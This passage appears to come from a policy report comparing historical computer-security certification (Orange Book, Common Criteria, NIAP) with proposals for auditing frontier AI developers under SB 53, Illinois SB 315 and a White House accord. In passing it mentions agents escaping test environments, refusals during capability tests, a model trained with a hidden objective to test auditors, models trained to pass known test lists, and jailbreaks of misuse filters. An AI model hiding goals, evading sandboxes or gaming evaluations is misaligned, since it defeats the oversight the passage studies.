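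A product can also earn a high grade against requirements written for an unrealistic threat. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 in an evaluation that Microsoft sponsored, according to *Data Protection and Security*, a METU course page. Most of the requirements came from the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), the official replacement for C2, rather than from Microsoft. This profile was for "non-hostile and well-managed" users, and for protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The NSA stated that it was not suitable against determined, hostile and well-funded attackers. The profile also assumed that every system the computer communicated with was under the same management and security policy, which is not true of a computer on the internet.

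The profile called only for EAL3. Shapiro (2002), in *Re*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, wondered how anyone could properly have issued an EAL4, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. Vendors can normally supply more evidence than a profile demands, so the grade was probably legitimate. But the extra evidence could only raise confidence that Windows was safe among friendly users. A customer worried about hackers would have learned this from the profile, not the grade. The example also shows that governments, like vendors, can write undemanding claims.

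### Protection Profiles and the end of the levels in the US

Vendors can't drop an awkward claim when they have to follow a profile that includes it. In 2006 the scheme generally didn't require them to follow one, although the Defense Department did where an approved profile existed. Larsen and colleagues heard in 20 interviews that conformance to a profile should be required, and in five that checking the vendor's own claims was enough. Producers in particular preferred not to be held to a profile. The NSA had written several profiles for national security systems, but nobody had written profiles for general use that covered core security features and made more modest demands for evidence.

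NIAP then moved from EALs to Protection Profiles. Vendors give different dates for the change. Forum Systems gives October 2009, while Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* says NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013. These dates could be the start and end of the same transition.

Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to an American agency for use in a national security system.

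- A technical community has already written the profile. According to NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), these groups include government agencies, product developers, integrators, testing laboratories and consultants, usually from several countries.
- The company writes a Security Target that claims "exact conformance", as the template for new profiles, Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for QQQQ*, requires. It must include everything the profile demands and can't add requirements from elsewhere. If the product has certain optional features, the company must also claim the requirements for those.
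- The profile has to cover the main purpose for which the company markets the product, according to a NIAP policy that atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* quotes. The company therefore can't certify just the login screen. If the product has wireless networking, NIAP may ask why the company hasn't claimed the wireless requirements too.
- A laboratory carries out the checks that the profile prescribes for each requirement, and the product passes or fails.

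Two certified firewalls have now met the same requirements under the same tests, so they are much easier to compare than two firewalls evaluated at EAL4 against different claims. But because the result is no longer a grade, a vendor can't earn a higher mark for exceeding the requirements.

Other countries moved in the same direction without abandoning the levels. The governments that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates met in Paris in September 2012, and all of them supported profiles written jointly by governments, vendors and laboratories to make results repeatable and comparable (CCRA Management Committee, *CCRA Vision Statement*, 2012). The plan was to lower the recognition limit for certificates without such a profile from EAL4 to EAL2, but two nations objected.

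NIAP went furthest with operating systems, the products for which the government had created the Orange Book. In early 2014, by Lipner's account, it stated that evaluating operating systems broadly did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would limit future evaluations to tightly specified tests of particular features. Members of the Common Criteria had already concluded that they gained nothing from detailed examinations based on extensive design documents. Their conclusion weighs against trying to certify AI systems by requiring more and more documentation.

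NIAP still evaluated some operating systems. Its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) lists a major revision in August 2015 and four later versions. The last two came more than three years apart, in April 2019 and September 2022. Of these two, only the 2022 version mentions two-factor authentication, which was not new by then.

Adding requirements takes time even when everyone knows what they should be. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) describes NIAP's plans for quantum-resistant encryption. NIST had already standardised the algorithms, but the schedule ran from updating the protection profiles in fiscal year 2025 to deploying products late in fiscal 2026.

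Testing laboratories have complained that the profiles leave them too little room for judgement. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) accused some governments of trying to make the profiles specific enough to program their evaluators, and argued that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". atsec has an interest in this argument because it is a laboratory that sells expert judgement. It is right that a prescribed test finds only the kind of flaw its writers thought of, but "no value" goes too far, because a firewall buyer wants to know that the product's basic functions work.

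Rolf counts 52 profiles and 81 completed evaluations in fiscal 2024. Nearly half of the evaluations were of network devices and only 5% were of operating systems. His overview of the product types NIAP covers includes mobile devices, encrypted storage and cloud products, but has no category for AI.

### Company frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks explaining how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around this approach, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

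SB 53 legally binds companies to their own commitments, but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or which tests it must pass. Each company in effect writes its own Security Target, with no Protection Profile that it has to follow.

A Common Criteria vendor at least has to let a laboratory check its claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

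Binding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to withholding a model if outside testers find a universal jailbreak within a month, and another commits to "appropriate safeguards". Only the first company can clearly violate its commitment. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Removing a commitment this way resembles deleting a claim from a Security Target, although Common Criteria customers couldn't count on a public explanation.

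### The case for letting developers write them

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach. Frontier developers have much of the relevant expertise. Rules made too early may also entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets the companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, so that later policies can be better informed. The state's job is to check the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this principle "trust but verify".

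The Orange Book supports the argument about timing. Its drafters were among the best experts in the field, yet they committed the government to controls that hardly anyone wanted. If officials had written detailed AI requirements in 2023, they would probably have focused more on chatbots' answers than on agents that break out of test environments.

Developers know best how to test their own models, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger is acceptable, because most of the people who would be harmed have no say in the company's decisions. A developer could propose the test and let someone else set the pass mark.

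Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that outside experts "still grade against standards set by providers", a problem that giving them more access would not solve. Her main example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused tasks when OpenAI tested it for dangerous abilities, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have succeeded. OpenAI made the cautious choice to count refusals as successes, and disclosed it. Another company could count them as failures and report that an equally capable model was less dangerous. An auditor could confirm that both companies had followed their own methods correctly.

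Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. She would have the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers make judgement calls. Each company would have to state what it decided at each point and why. The list would be like a Protection Profile that contains the questions but not the answers. It seems a sensible first step because regulators could write it without waiting for the science to settle, but a company could give bad answers and still comply.

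Ziosi and the other contributors accept that California's approach needs strengthening. As they wrote in November 2026, the state was putting the law into practice and deciding, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

### Shared requirements in 2026

The organisations best placed to write something like a Protection Profile for AI have mostly produced more general guidance. NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a "profile" of it for generative AI in 2024. Despite the name, the profile lists suggested actions and contains no tests to pass. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued draft practices for running and reporting automated benchmark tests of language models, but these do not specify what result is good enough.

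ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, does lead to a certificate. But it covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on safety frameworks and testing. It is the closest thing to a technical community for frontier AI, but it is an industry body, whereas government customers and independent laboratories sit on NIAP's. (The EU has its own Code of Practice and is preparing harmonised standards.)

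The following versions of a requirement for a misuse filter are invented, and show how much could depend on the author.

| Author | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Government | The model must have a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. |
| Developer | Our filter makes it significantly harder for beginners to get help with biological weapons. |
| Technical community | Four experts with ordinary customer accounts each attack the product for 14 days. It fails if any of them finds a technique that works on most of a secret list of harmful requests. |

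The government's version requires a feature but no evidence that it works. The developer's version describes the right goal, but "significantly" could mean almost anything. With the technical community's version, two laboratories would have a fair chance of reaching the same verdict, and customers could compare products. An evaluation against it would still miss an attack that takes three weeks, or a model that helps with some other weapon.

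The list has to be secret because an AI developer could train a model to refuse just the requests on it, even by accident if the list ends up in the training data. A firewall that passes published tests, by contrast, does have the features they check for. An AI profile should publish the procedure, including the testers' skill, time and access, but keep the questions private. In the trial at Google, the company couldn't see the evaluators' questions, which suggests that this is feasible, at least for a small model.

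Technical communities could start by writing requirements for sandboxes, controls on access to the model weights, logs of what agents do, and misuse filters, which are the parts of an AI system that most resemble ordinary security products. They could not yet write a good test for whether a model has hidden goals, so developers will have to keep making their own argument about this in a safety case, and outsiders will have to judge it without an agreed pass mark.

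## Who evaluates, who pays, and who checks the evaluators

The quality of a test that needs four skilled attackers depends on how good those four people are, so somebody has to choose them, pay them and check their work. Under the Orange Book, the US government did all of this. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a private laboratory, and a government body checks the laboratory's work. The outside audits that American companies and legislators agreed on in 2026 mostly follow the Common Criteria design, but they lack an established body to check the auditors.

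### Government evaluators

The National Security Agency's evaluation centre evaluated products with its own staff and people from federally funded research organisations such as MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation. The government paid for their work and did not charge the vendor. The vendor still had to write the design documents, answer the evaluators' questions and make the changes they asked for, which could take years of engineers' time at the higher classes.

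There was only one evaluator, so vendors could not look for a more lenient one. Its staff did not depend on vendors for income, so they could give IBM a disappointing C1 without worrying about losing its business. But they also had little reason to hurry, and a vendor whose evaluation stalled could not take it to another evaluator.

Governments have interests too. The NSA also collected intelligence from other people's computers, so it had some reason not to want every computer to be secure. The government is a large customer for AI and often promotes it. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports President Trump's promise never to hold back AI, which he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution did. Civil servants who work for a president with that view might find it hard to fail an important American model.

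### Licensed laboratories

A company that wants a Common Criteria certificate for a router hires a laboratory licensed by a national scheme and agrees on a price with it. The laboratory examines the router and writes a technical report. The scheme's certifiers read the report, question the laboratory and decide whether to issue the certificate, which the other member countries then recognise. The schemes also check one another by occasionally sending experts to observe each other's work.

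The weakness is that the vendor is the laboratory's customer. Anderson complains that vendors look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, charge the least and finish soonest. This can cause harm even without bribery, because a laboratory that finds more problems takes longer and costs its clients more, so it tends to lose business to one that finds fewer.

The certifiers are supposed to prevent this, and they can withdraw a laboratory's licence. But they mostly see what the laboratory wrote down. If its staff never thought of an attack, it won't be in the report. Withdrawing a licence is also drastic, because it would strand the laboratory's other clients in the middle of their evaluations.

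The checks failed badly in one case. In 2008 Anderson and two Cambridge colleagues, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch, found that criminals could tap two common models of card terminal and record customers' PINs, using a paper clip for one and a needle for the other. The British banks' trade association had described the terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but would not name the laboratory that had evaluated them. The government body behind the British scheme said it had never certified them. Shoppers could hardly have known that "evaluated" and "certified" meant different things. Nobody with authority over the laboratory took responsibility for its work.

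Mutual recognition gives vendors a second way to shop around. If one country's scheme is strict, a vendor can go to a laboratory in another member country and use the certificate at home.

The member governments reduced this risk in 2014 by lowering the recognition limit as planned. They still recognise certificates up to EAL4 if the evaluation follows a Protection Profile written by an international technical community, but they recognise all others only up to EAL2. A laboratory can still evaluate a product at EAL5, but foreign governments only have to accept the part of the work that EAL2 covers.

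A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher grades, up to EAL7 for smart cards. Those countries had fewer laboratories to monitor, and their smart card specialists met regularly to compare attack methods.

Mutual recognition for AI would probably develop the same way. A regulator in Brussels could fairly easily accept an American laboratory's result on an agreed jailbreak test. The regulator would need to trust the laboratory's evaluators much more to accept their opinion that a company isn't hiding a training run.

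### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models don't hack other systems.
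- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helped design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then gives those controls a favourable report.

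Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so minimum qualifications for auditors would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. Her description of the accord still seems right. In Mascellino's layer-by-layer account of the text, the third layer contains the word "independent" but no test of independence. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also apparently lets a company choose whichever it prefers. An auditor in the usual sense checks whether a company follows its procedures, whereas an evaluator might spend a month trying to break the model.

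The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Those standards could fill these gaps, but the companies would then be writing the rules for their own auditors. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues report, and called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal requirements, although according to its text, turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense.

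The most promising part of the accord is the board committee, which oversees the auditors' reports. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company in 2000 than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then made a committee of independent directors at each listed company responsible for hiring and paying its auditor, so that executives no longer chose who examined their work. The accord's committee would be a stronger check if it also hired the auditors and decided what they should examine.

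### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California and New York only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

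Law firms disagree about what the Illinois auditor has to check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists compliance with the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls for complying. Latham & Watkins also applies the audit to the Act's requirements in general. But DLA Piper (2026), quoting the law, confines the audit to the section on safety frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini gives a similar account. The narrower reading is probably safer because it stays closest to the law's wording. Under that reading, an auditor might not have to check whether a company reported safety incidents on time.

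On either reading, the auditor has to compare the company with its own safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily.

The rules about the auditor are more detailed than the accord's:

- The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in frontier AI safety.
- The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary from a company that sells technology to governments.
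- The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, as Wilson Sonsini explain.
- The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied, and the public gets a summary and a redacted version within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive it too.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one.

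Some of these rules are weaker than they look. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the law as requiring the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI. An auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still get half its income from that developer's fees. Because the developer hires the auditor, it can shop around as Common Criteria vendors do, but unlike them it isn't limited to a list of licensed laboratories.

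Anthropic, which the law is likely to cover, was among those whose concerns led to amendments. According to The X Radio, the amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. It makes sense to consult companies because they know what an audit would involve, but somebody should also ask experienced auditors what a company could get away with under the final wording.

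### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) includes a part on independent verification. One of the draft's definitions covers entities that control each other through an intermediary. If that definition applied to verifiers, a developer couldn't set up a company, have that company set up another, and call the second one independent.

The other definition, of artificial intelligence itself, covers any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve its performance when exposed to data, which includes many spam filters. A duty to get outside verification would need to apply much more narrowly, or the country would quickly run short of verifiers.

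Any federal scheme must also specify what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two company proposals. OpenAI's would have an evaluator who cannot block a model's release, while Anthropic's, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

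Anthropic's version gives the public more protection if the tests are good, but it also makes the choice of evaluator matter more. A developer gains little from finding a lenient evaluator if the worst outcome is an embarrassing report, but it could gain billions of dollars if a bad result would keep its model off the market. Letting developers choose their evaluators is therefore riskier in schemes that give evaluators more power.

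### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's risk assessment when the company voluntarily gives them access, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticized the staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

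Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, including its internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other projects. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report.

By the autumn METR had much better access to Anthropic, with its own staff working inside the company. In November it found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had raised this as a possibility in May, and by its later estimate it was already happening. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

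Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. The company says the evidence could help other developers, which is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. Auditors can help readers by reporting on what is missing. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and discussed the redactions. Auditors should always discuss redactions and say plainly whether the missing material would change a reader's mind.

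The case is also unusual in how the evaluator was funded. METR relies mainly on donations, and as of 2025 it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some had given it free access to models and computing credits. It therefore risked no fee by contradicting Anthropic, though Anthropic could have stopped inviting it to evaluate. Anthropic nevertheless allowed METR to publish its conclusion that Anthropic's report had got an important matter wrong. This is encouraging, but the companies that volunteer for such scrutiny are probably not the ones that need it most.

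### Taking the choice away from the company

There is good experimental evidence that auditors report more accurately when their client doesn't choose or pay them. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually well above it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a random selection of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

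The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far easier than judging a safety case. Still, the remedy worked against the same incentive that Anderson complains about in laboratories.

Illinois could copy this arrangement with few changes. Large developers already have to pay fees towards the cost of administering SB 315, The X Radio reports. The state could raise those fees, use the proceeds to pay auditors, and assign each company an auditor from an approved list.

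Companies would reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to people they had not chosen, because every extra person who can read training methods or copy weights is another target for spies. Random assignment also works poorly if only three organisations on the list can do the job and one of them specialises in biology. A more modest version would let the company hire its main auditor while the state chose a second team to repeat a small sample of the work. The main auditor wouldn't know in advance which part the second team would check.

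### Checking the auditors

Someone also has to decide which organisations belong on the list. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Public companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the auditors it inspects.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* recommended something similar for computer security, a private non-profit foundation whose tasks would include evaluating products. The council thought the work needed more independence from both government and vendors than either existing arrangement could provide.

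RAND's compliance models for AI security differ in who would approve developers. In one, the government authorises developers for federal use. FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud services, already works roughly this way, and the cloud companies pay its accredited assessors. In another, an industry consortium certifies firms, much as the big payment card companies set up a council that qualifies people to check shops' card security. An industry body can move quickly and knows the technology. Card companies also have a reason to want strict assessors, because they lose money when a shop leaks card numbers. But if an AI model helps someone build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the industry, which makes a consortium of AI developers a less natural choice.

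Whoever runs the list has to decide what counts as competence. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent review of the auditors' work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the same subject.

Credentials are a weak guide to an auditor's skill in such a young field, and a practical examination would be better. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An accrediting body could set similar exercises every year, with a new planted flaw each time, and publish how often each auditor found the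 flaw. It could also include a flawed model in an auditor's ordinary work without warning, though it would need a developer's help.

Even honest and capable auditors will miss things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise. But it adds that evaluations often fail to measure what they are meant to, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. An oversight board that can catch auditors who skip tests still can't easily catch errors caused by flaws in the best available test.

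### How many auditors there are

Brundage and colleagues think that auditing capacity has to grow quickly, and part of the problem is the number of auditors needed. METR's study of one subject at one company took about half a person-year. If a full audit took four times as much work and eight developers each needed one every year, the audits would require 16 people working full time. Continuous audits by several independent teams, as AAL-3 and AAL-4 require, might take a few hundred people, and a law that covered ordinary businesses using AI would require many thousands.

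Finding even 16 may be hard, because they could earn far more at the companies they would audit. The work also needs two kinds of knowledge. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while traditional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

Mixed teams are one solution. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and the company behind the AI agent standard AIUC-1. It combines an established examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This suits a business that sells a customer-service agent, but it is very different from checking a frontier developer's largest training runs.

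Many of the people who could audit a frontier developer have worked at one, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, did at OpenAI. They know where problems are likely to be, but they also have friends at the companies and sometimes own shares in them. It seems reasonable to make auditors sell their shares and wait a few years before auditing a former employer. Banning former employees from auditing any AI company would remove the obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who would know what to look for.

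## Evaluation time against product release cycles

Even a skilled and independent auditor can finish too late. If an evaluation starts on the day a product goes on sale and takes 12 months, and the vendor ships a new version every three months, the certificate arrives four versions late. More generally, if an evaluation takes *T* months and starts *h* months before release, and a new version ships every *R* months, the certificate is (*T* − *h*)/*R* versions late. Evaluators can reduce the lag by working faster or starting earlier. They can also certify only what has changed since the last version, which reduces *T* for every version after the first.

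### How long evaluations took and what they cost

Around 1990, vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product, but Orange Book evaluations tended to start late in that cycle. According to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, the rating often came out after newer technology had replaced the product. A staff member at the government's evaluation centre admitted, "We don't speed things up." The centre was completing about five evaluations a year, and many of its evaluators had little experience of complex systems.

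The database company Sybase spent five years on a server designed to meet B1 and released it in February 1990. The government had not finished its criteria for databases, and once it had, the evaluators would need at least six months to give an opinion. The Air Force adopted the server anyway and expected to use it for a full year before seeing any evaluation results.

By about 1996, evaluations took less time. *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, from the NSA's evaluation centre (NCSC), puts a C2 or B1 evaluation at about a year. That year began after a readiness review, in which about five evaluators spent 7 to 10 days checking that the vendor's documents and tests were complete. The centre advised vendors to hold the review eight months before release, so that the rating would arrive about four months after release. Evaluations were shorter partly because they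 started later, as earlier ones had included the time vendors spent fixing their documents.

Estimates for the Common Criteria vary widely:

- The University of Texas at Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a lecture, gives four to six months and $100,000 to $170,000 for EAL2, and one to two years and $300,000 to $750,000 for EAL4.
- Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports an estimate of two years and $250,000 for a typical evaluation.
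- FCW's *GAO* (2006) quotes a Cisco manager who thought six months would be ideal but said that 10 to 18 was common.

Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a study of the American scheme by Congress's auditors, found that vendors count from the day they decide to seek a certificate to the day they receive it, while laboratories count from the day they sign the contract to the day they finish testing. Vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. If the laboratory then takes four to six months at EAL2, the vendor has waited 10 to 12 months, which fits the lower end of Cisco's range.

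Products also had to wait for the government's validators, the officials and contractors who checked the laboratories' work and who were scarce. The scheme lost about ten of them in fiscal 2005, and a replacement took 12 to 24 months to train. Between January 2002 and February 2006, the list of evaluated products grew from about 20 to 127, or roughly two a month. By the end of that period, five to seven products were entering evaluation every month and 142 were in progress, about two years' worth at that rate.

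The National Research Council's *The Need to Establish an Information Security Foundation* (1991) argued that vendors should pay for evaluations so that evaluators could hire enough people to keep up with product cycles. Under the Common Criteria, vendors did pay the laboratories, and the United States soon had ten of them. But the government still paid the validators, so the shortage moved from evaluators to validators. NIAP then planned to charge for validation too. An AI scheme that pays for plenty of auditors but relies on a small public office to approve their reports could face the same shortage.

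### The lag at an AI developer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in mid-April, ten weeks later. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. In November, METR published a verdict on the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. The table compares these times with a ten-week release interval, assuming each evaluation starts at release.

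| Evaluation | Time | Release interval | Versions late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook example | 12 months | 3 months | 4 |
| METR's research study | 11 weeks | 10 weeks | About 1 |
| METR's verdict on the mid-July models | About 4 months | 10 weeks | Nearly 2 |
| An evaluation as long as EAL4 | 1 to 2 years | 10 weeks | 5 to 10 |

The table slightly understates the problem, since Anthropic released other models between those two and METR covered only part of what a full audit would. But some findings stay relevant across versions. METR's conclusion about the pace of Anthropic's research was still informative after the next release, whereas a test of whether outsiders can jailbreak Opus 4.6 provides little information about Opus 4.7.

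More money would not solve this problem for a company that wanted a complete new evaluation of every version. If each evaluation took as long as one at EAL4 and the company released a version every ten weeks, it would have five to ten evaluations under way at any time, each with its own team asking the same engineers for documents.

### Certifying only the changes

The Orange Book's solution was the Ratings Maintenance Phase (RAMP), whose first rules date from June 1989. An employee of the vendor, called the "vendor security analyst", examined the security effects of each change as the developers made it. A government contact followed the work, and a board of experienced evaluators recommended whether the new version should keep the old rating. NCSC's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document* (1995) also provides for audits. NCSC designed the programme for C2 and B1, the classes whose products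 were simplest to assess. The UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *Certificate Maintenance Scheme Description* (1996) describes a similar British programme, in which a "developer security analyst" has the same role.

RAMP gave up some independence because a vendor's employee judged the vendor's own product. The National Research Council rejected a comparable arrangement, in which an agency would only review the vendor's tests, because evaluating computers takes so much judgement that vendor staff could hardly be unbiased. This is a serious objection, but RAMP still seems a reasonable trade-off for small changes to a C2 system. Outsiders had examined the original product, and the analyst saw every change, which a visiting evaluator would not. An AI company's analyst would need protection from dismissal, since they would sometimes have to tell managers to delay a release.

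The Common Criteria's version of RAMP, assurance continuity, dates from 2004. The vendor writes an analysis of what it has changed and how this affects security. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate without sending the product back to a laboratory. Major changes need a new evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results. In *LSPP requirements* (Schaufler, 2006), a developer of secure operating systems jokes that the real equivalent of RAMP was another evaluation, supposedly "no big deal" because the vendor had saved all the work from the last one.

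Under assurance continuity, the certification body checks that changes to a product did not weaken it, but nobody retests the product against attack techniques invented since the original evaluation. A vendor could therefore keep a certificate for years while the product became steadily easier to break. This would be a serious omission for AI, since a new jailbreak can defeat a model that hasn't changed.

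The EU's Common Criteria scheme, in operation since February 2025, lets a laboratory evaluate the vendor's method of producing patches together with the product. What happens to each later patch depends on what it changes:

- If it affects only parts outside the target of evaluation, the vendor just reports it.
- If it is a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the vendor sends it to the laboratory for review.
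- If it fixes a critical vulnerability, the vendor can release it while the laboratory is still examining it.

The vendor has five working days to report or submit the patch. Customers may therefore run code that no outsider has checked for a while, but that is better than making them run code with a known critical flaw.

Other schemes limit the time instead. NIAP gives laboratories about six months to finish an evaluation against one of its Protection Profiles, which is feasible because the profile prescribes the tests and doesn't require the design documents that EAL4 does. France's cybersecurity agency offers a lighter certificate that allows the laboratory about 25 working days of effort, plus 10 if the product uses cryptography. The evaluators try to break the product and stop when the time is up. Vendors know in advance what they will pay and when they will have an answer, but a flaw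 that takes 40 days to find will go unnoticed. Time-limited testing would suit AI misuse filters quite well, as long as the certificate stated how many days the testers had.

### When a certificate discourages patching

A certificate covers one exact version of a product, so a customer who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version. Cautious purchasing officers can then prefer the unpatched version, even though it is less secure.

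Windows 2000 went on sale in February 2000 and received its EAL4 certificate in October 2002. The certificate covered the system with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. In July 2003 Microsoft patched a flaw in how Windows handled requests from other computers, and in August the Blaster worm used that flaw to spread around the world. An office that had kept strictly to the evaluated configuration would have been exposed to the worm, because installing the patch meant departing from that configuration.

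Ten of the 18 agencies that told GAO about buying evaluated products complained that the listed versions were not the latest. They could buy an old version, apply for more time to comply with the purchasing rule, or go without.

An AI company usually controls when its system is patched. If its certificate lapses whenever it changes its misuse filter, a company that discovers a jailbreak has a reason to leave the filter alone until the auditors return. An AI scheme should copy the European rule for critical vulnerabilities and let the company strengthen a safeguard immediately, provided it tells the auditors within a few days. The auditors would still have to check the change, because a new filter that blocks one jailbreak can make another possible.

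Customers can refuse to install a patch on their own computers, but the provider of a hosted model can change it overnight without telling them. Some providers offer fixed versions, which help a hospital that has tested a model carefully and doesn't want it to change unexpectedly. But the provider has to be able to withdraw a fixed version if it later finds a dangerous flaw.

### The 30-day government review

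Most of these schemes allow a product to go on sale before the evaluation ends. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models the arrangement covers.

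In the formula, the head start equals the evaluation time, so the result arrives on release day and the lag is zero. The review also needn't make releases less frequent. If a company finishes a model every ten weeks and works on the next one during the review, the public gets each model a month later but still gets one every ten weeks.

The disadvantage is that 30 days leaves little time for testing. Ten thousand copies of an AI agent could complete 300,000 day-long tasks in that time. If none failed, reviewers could rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, compared with 1 in 300,000 after 90 days. A single expert also couldn't find a jailbreak that takes two months to find, although a larger team might.

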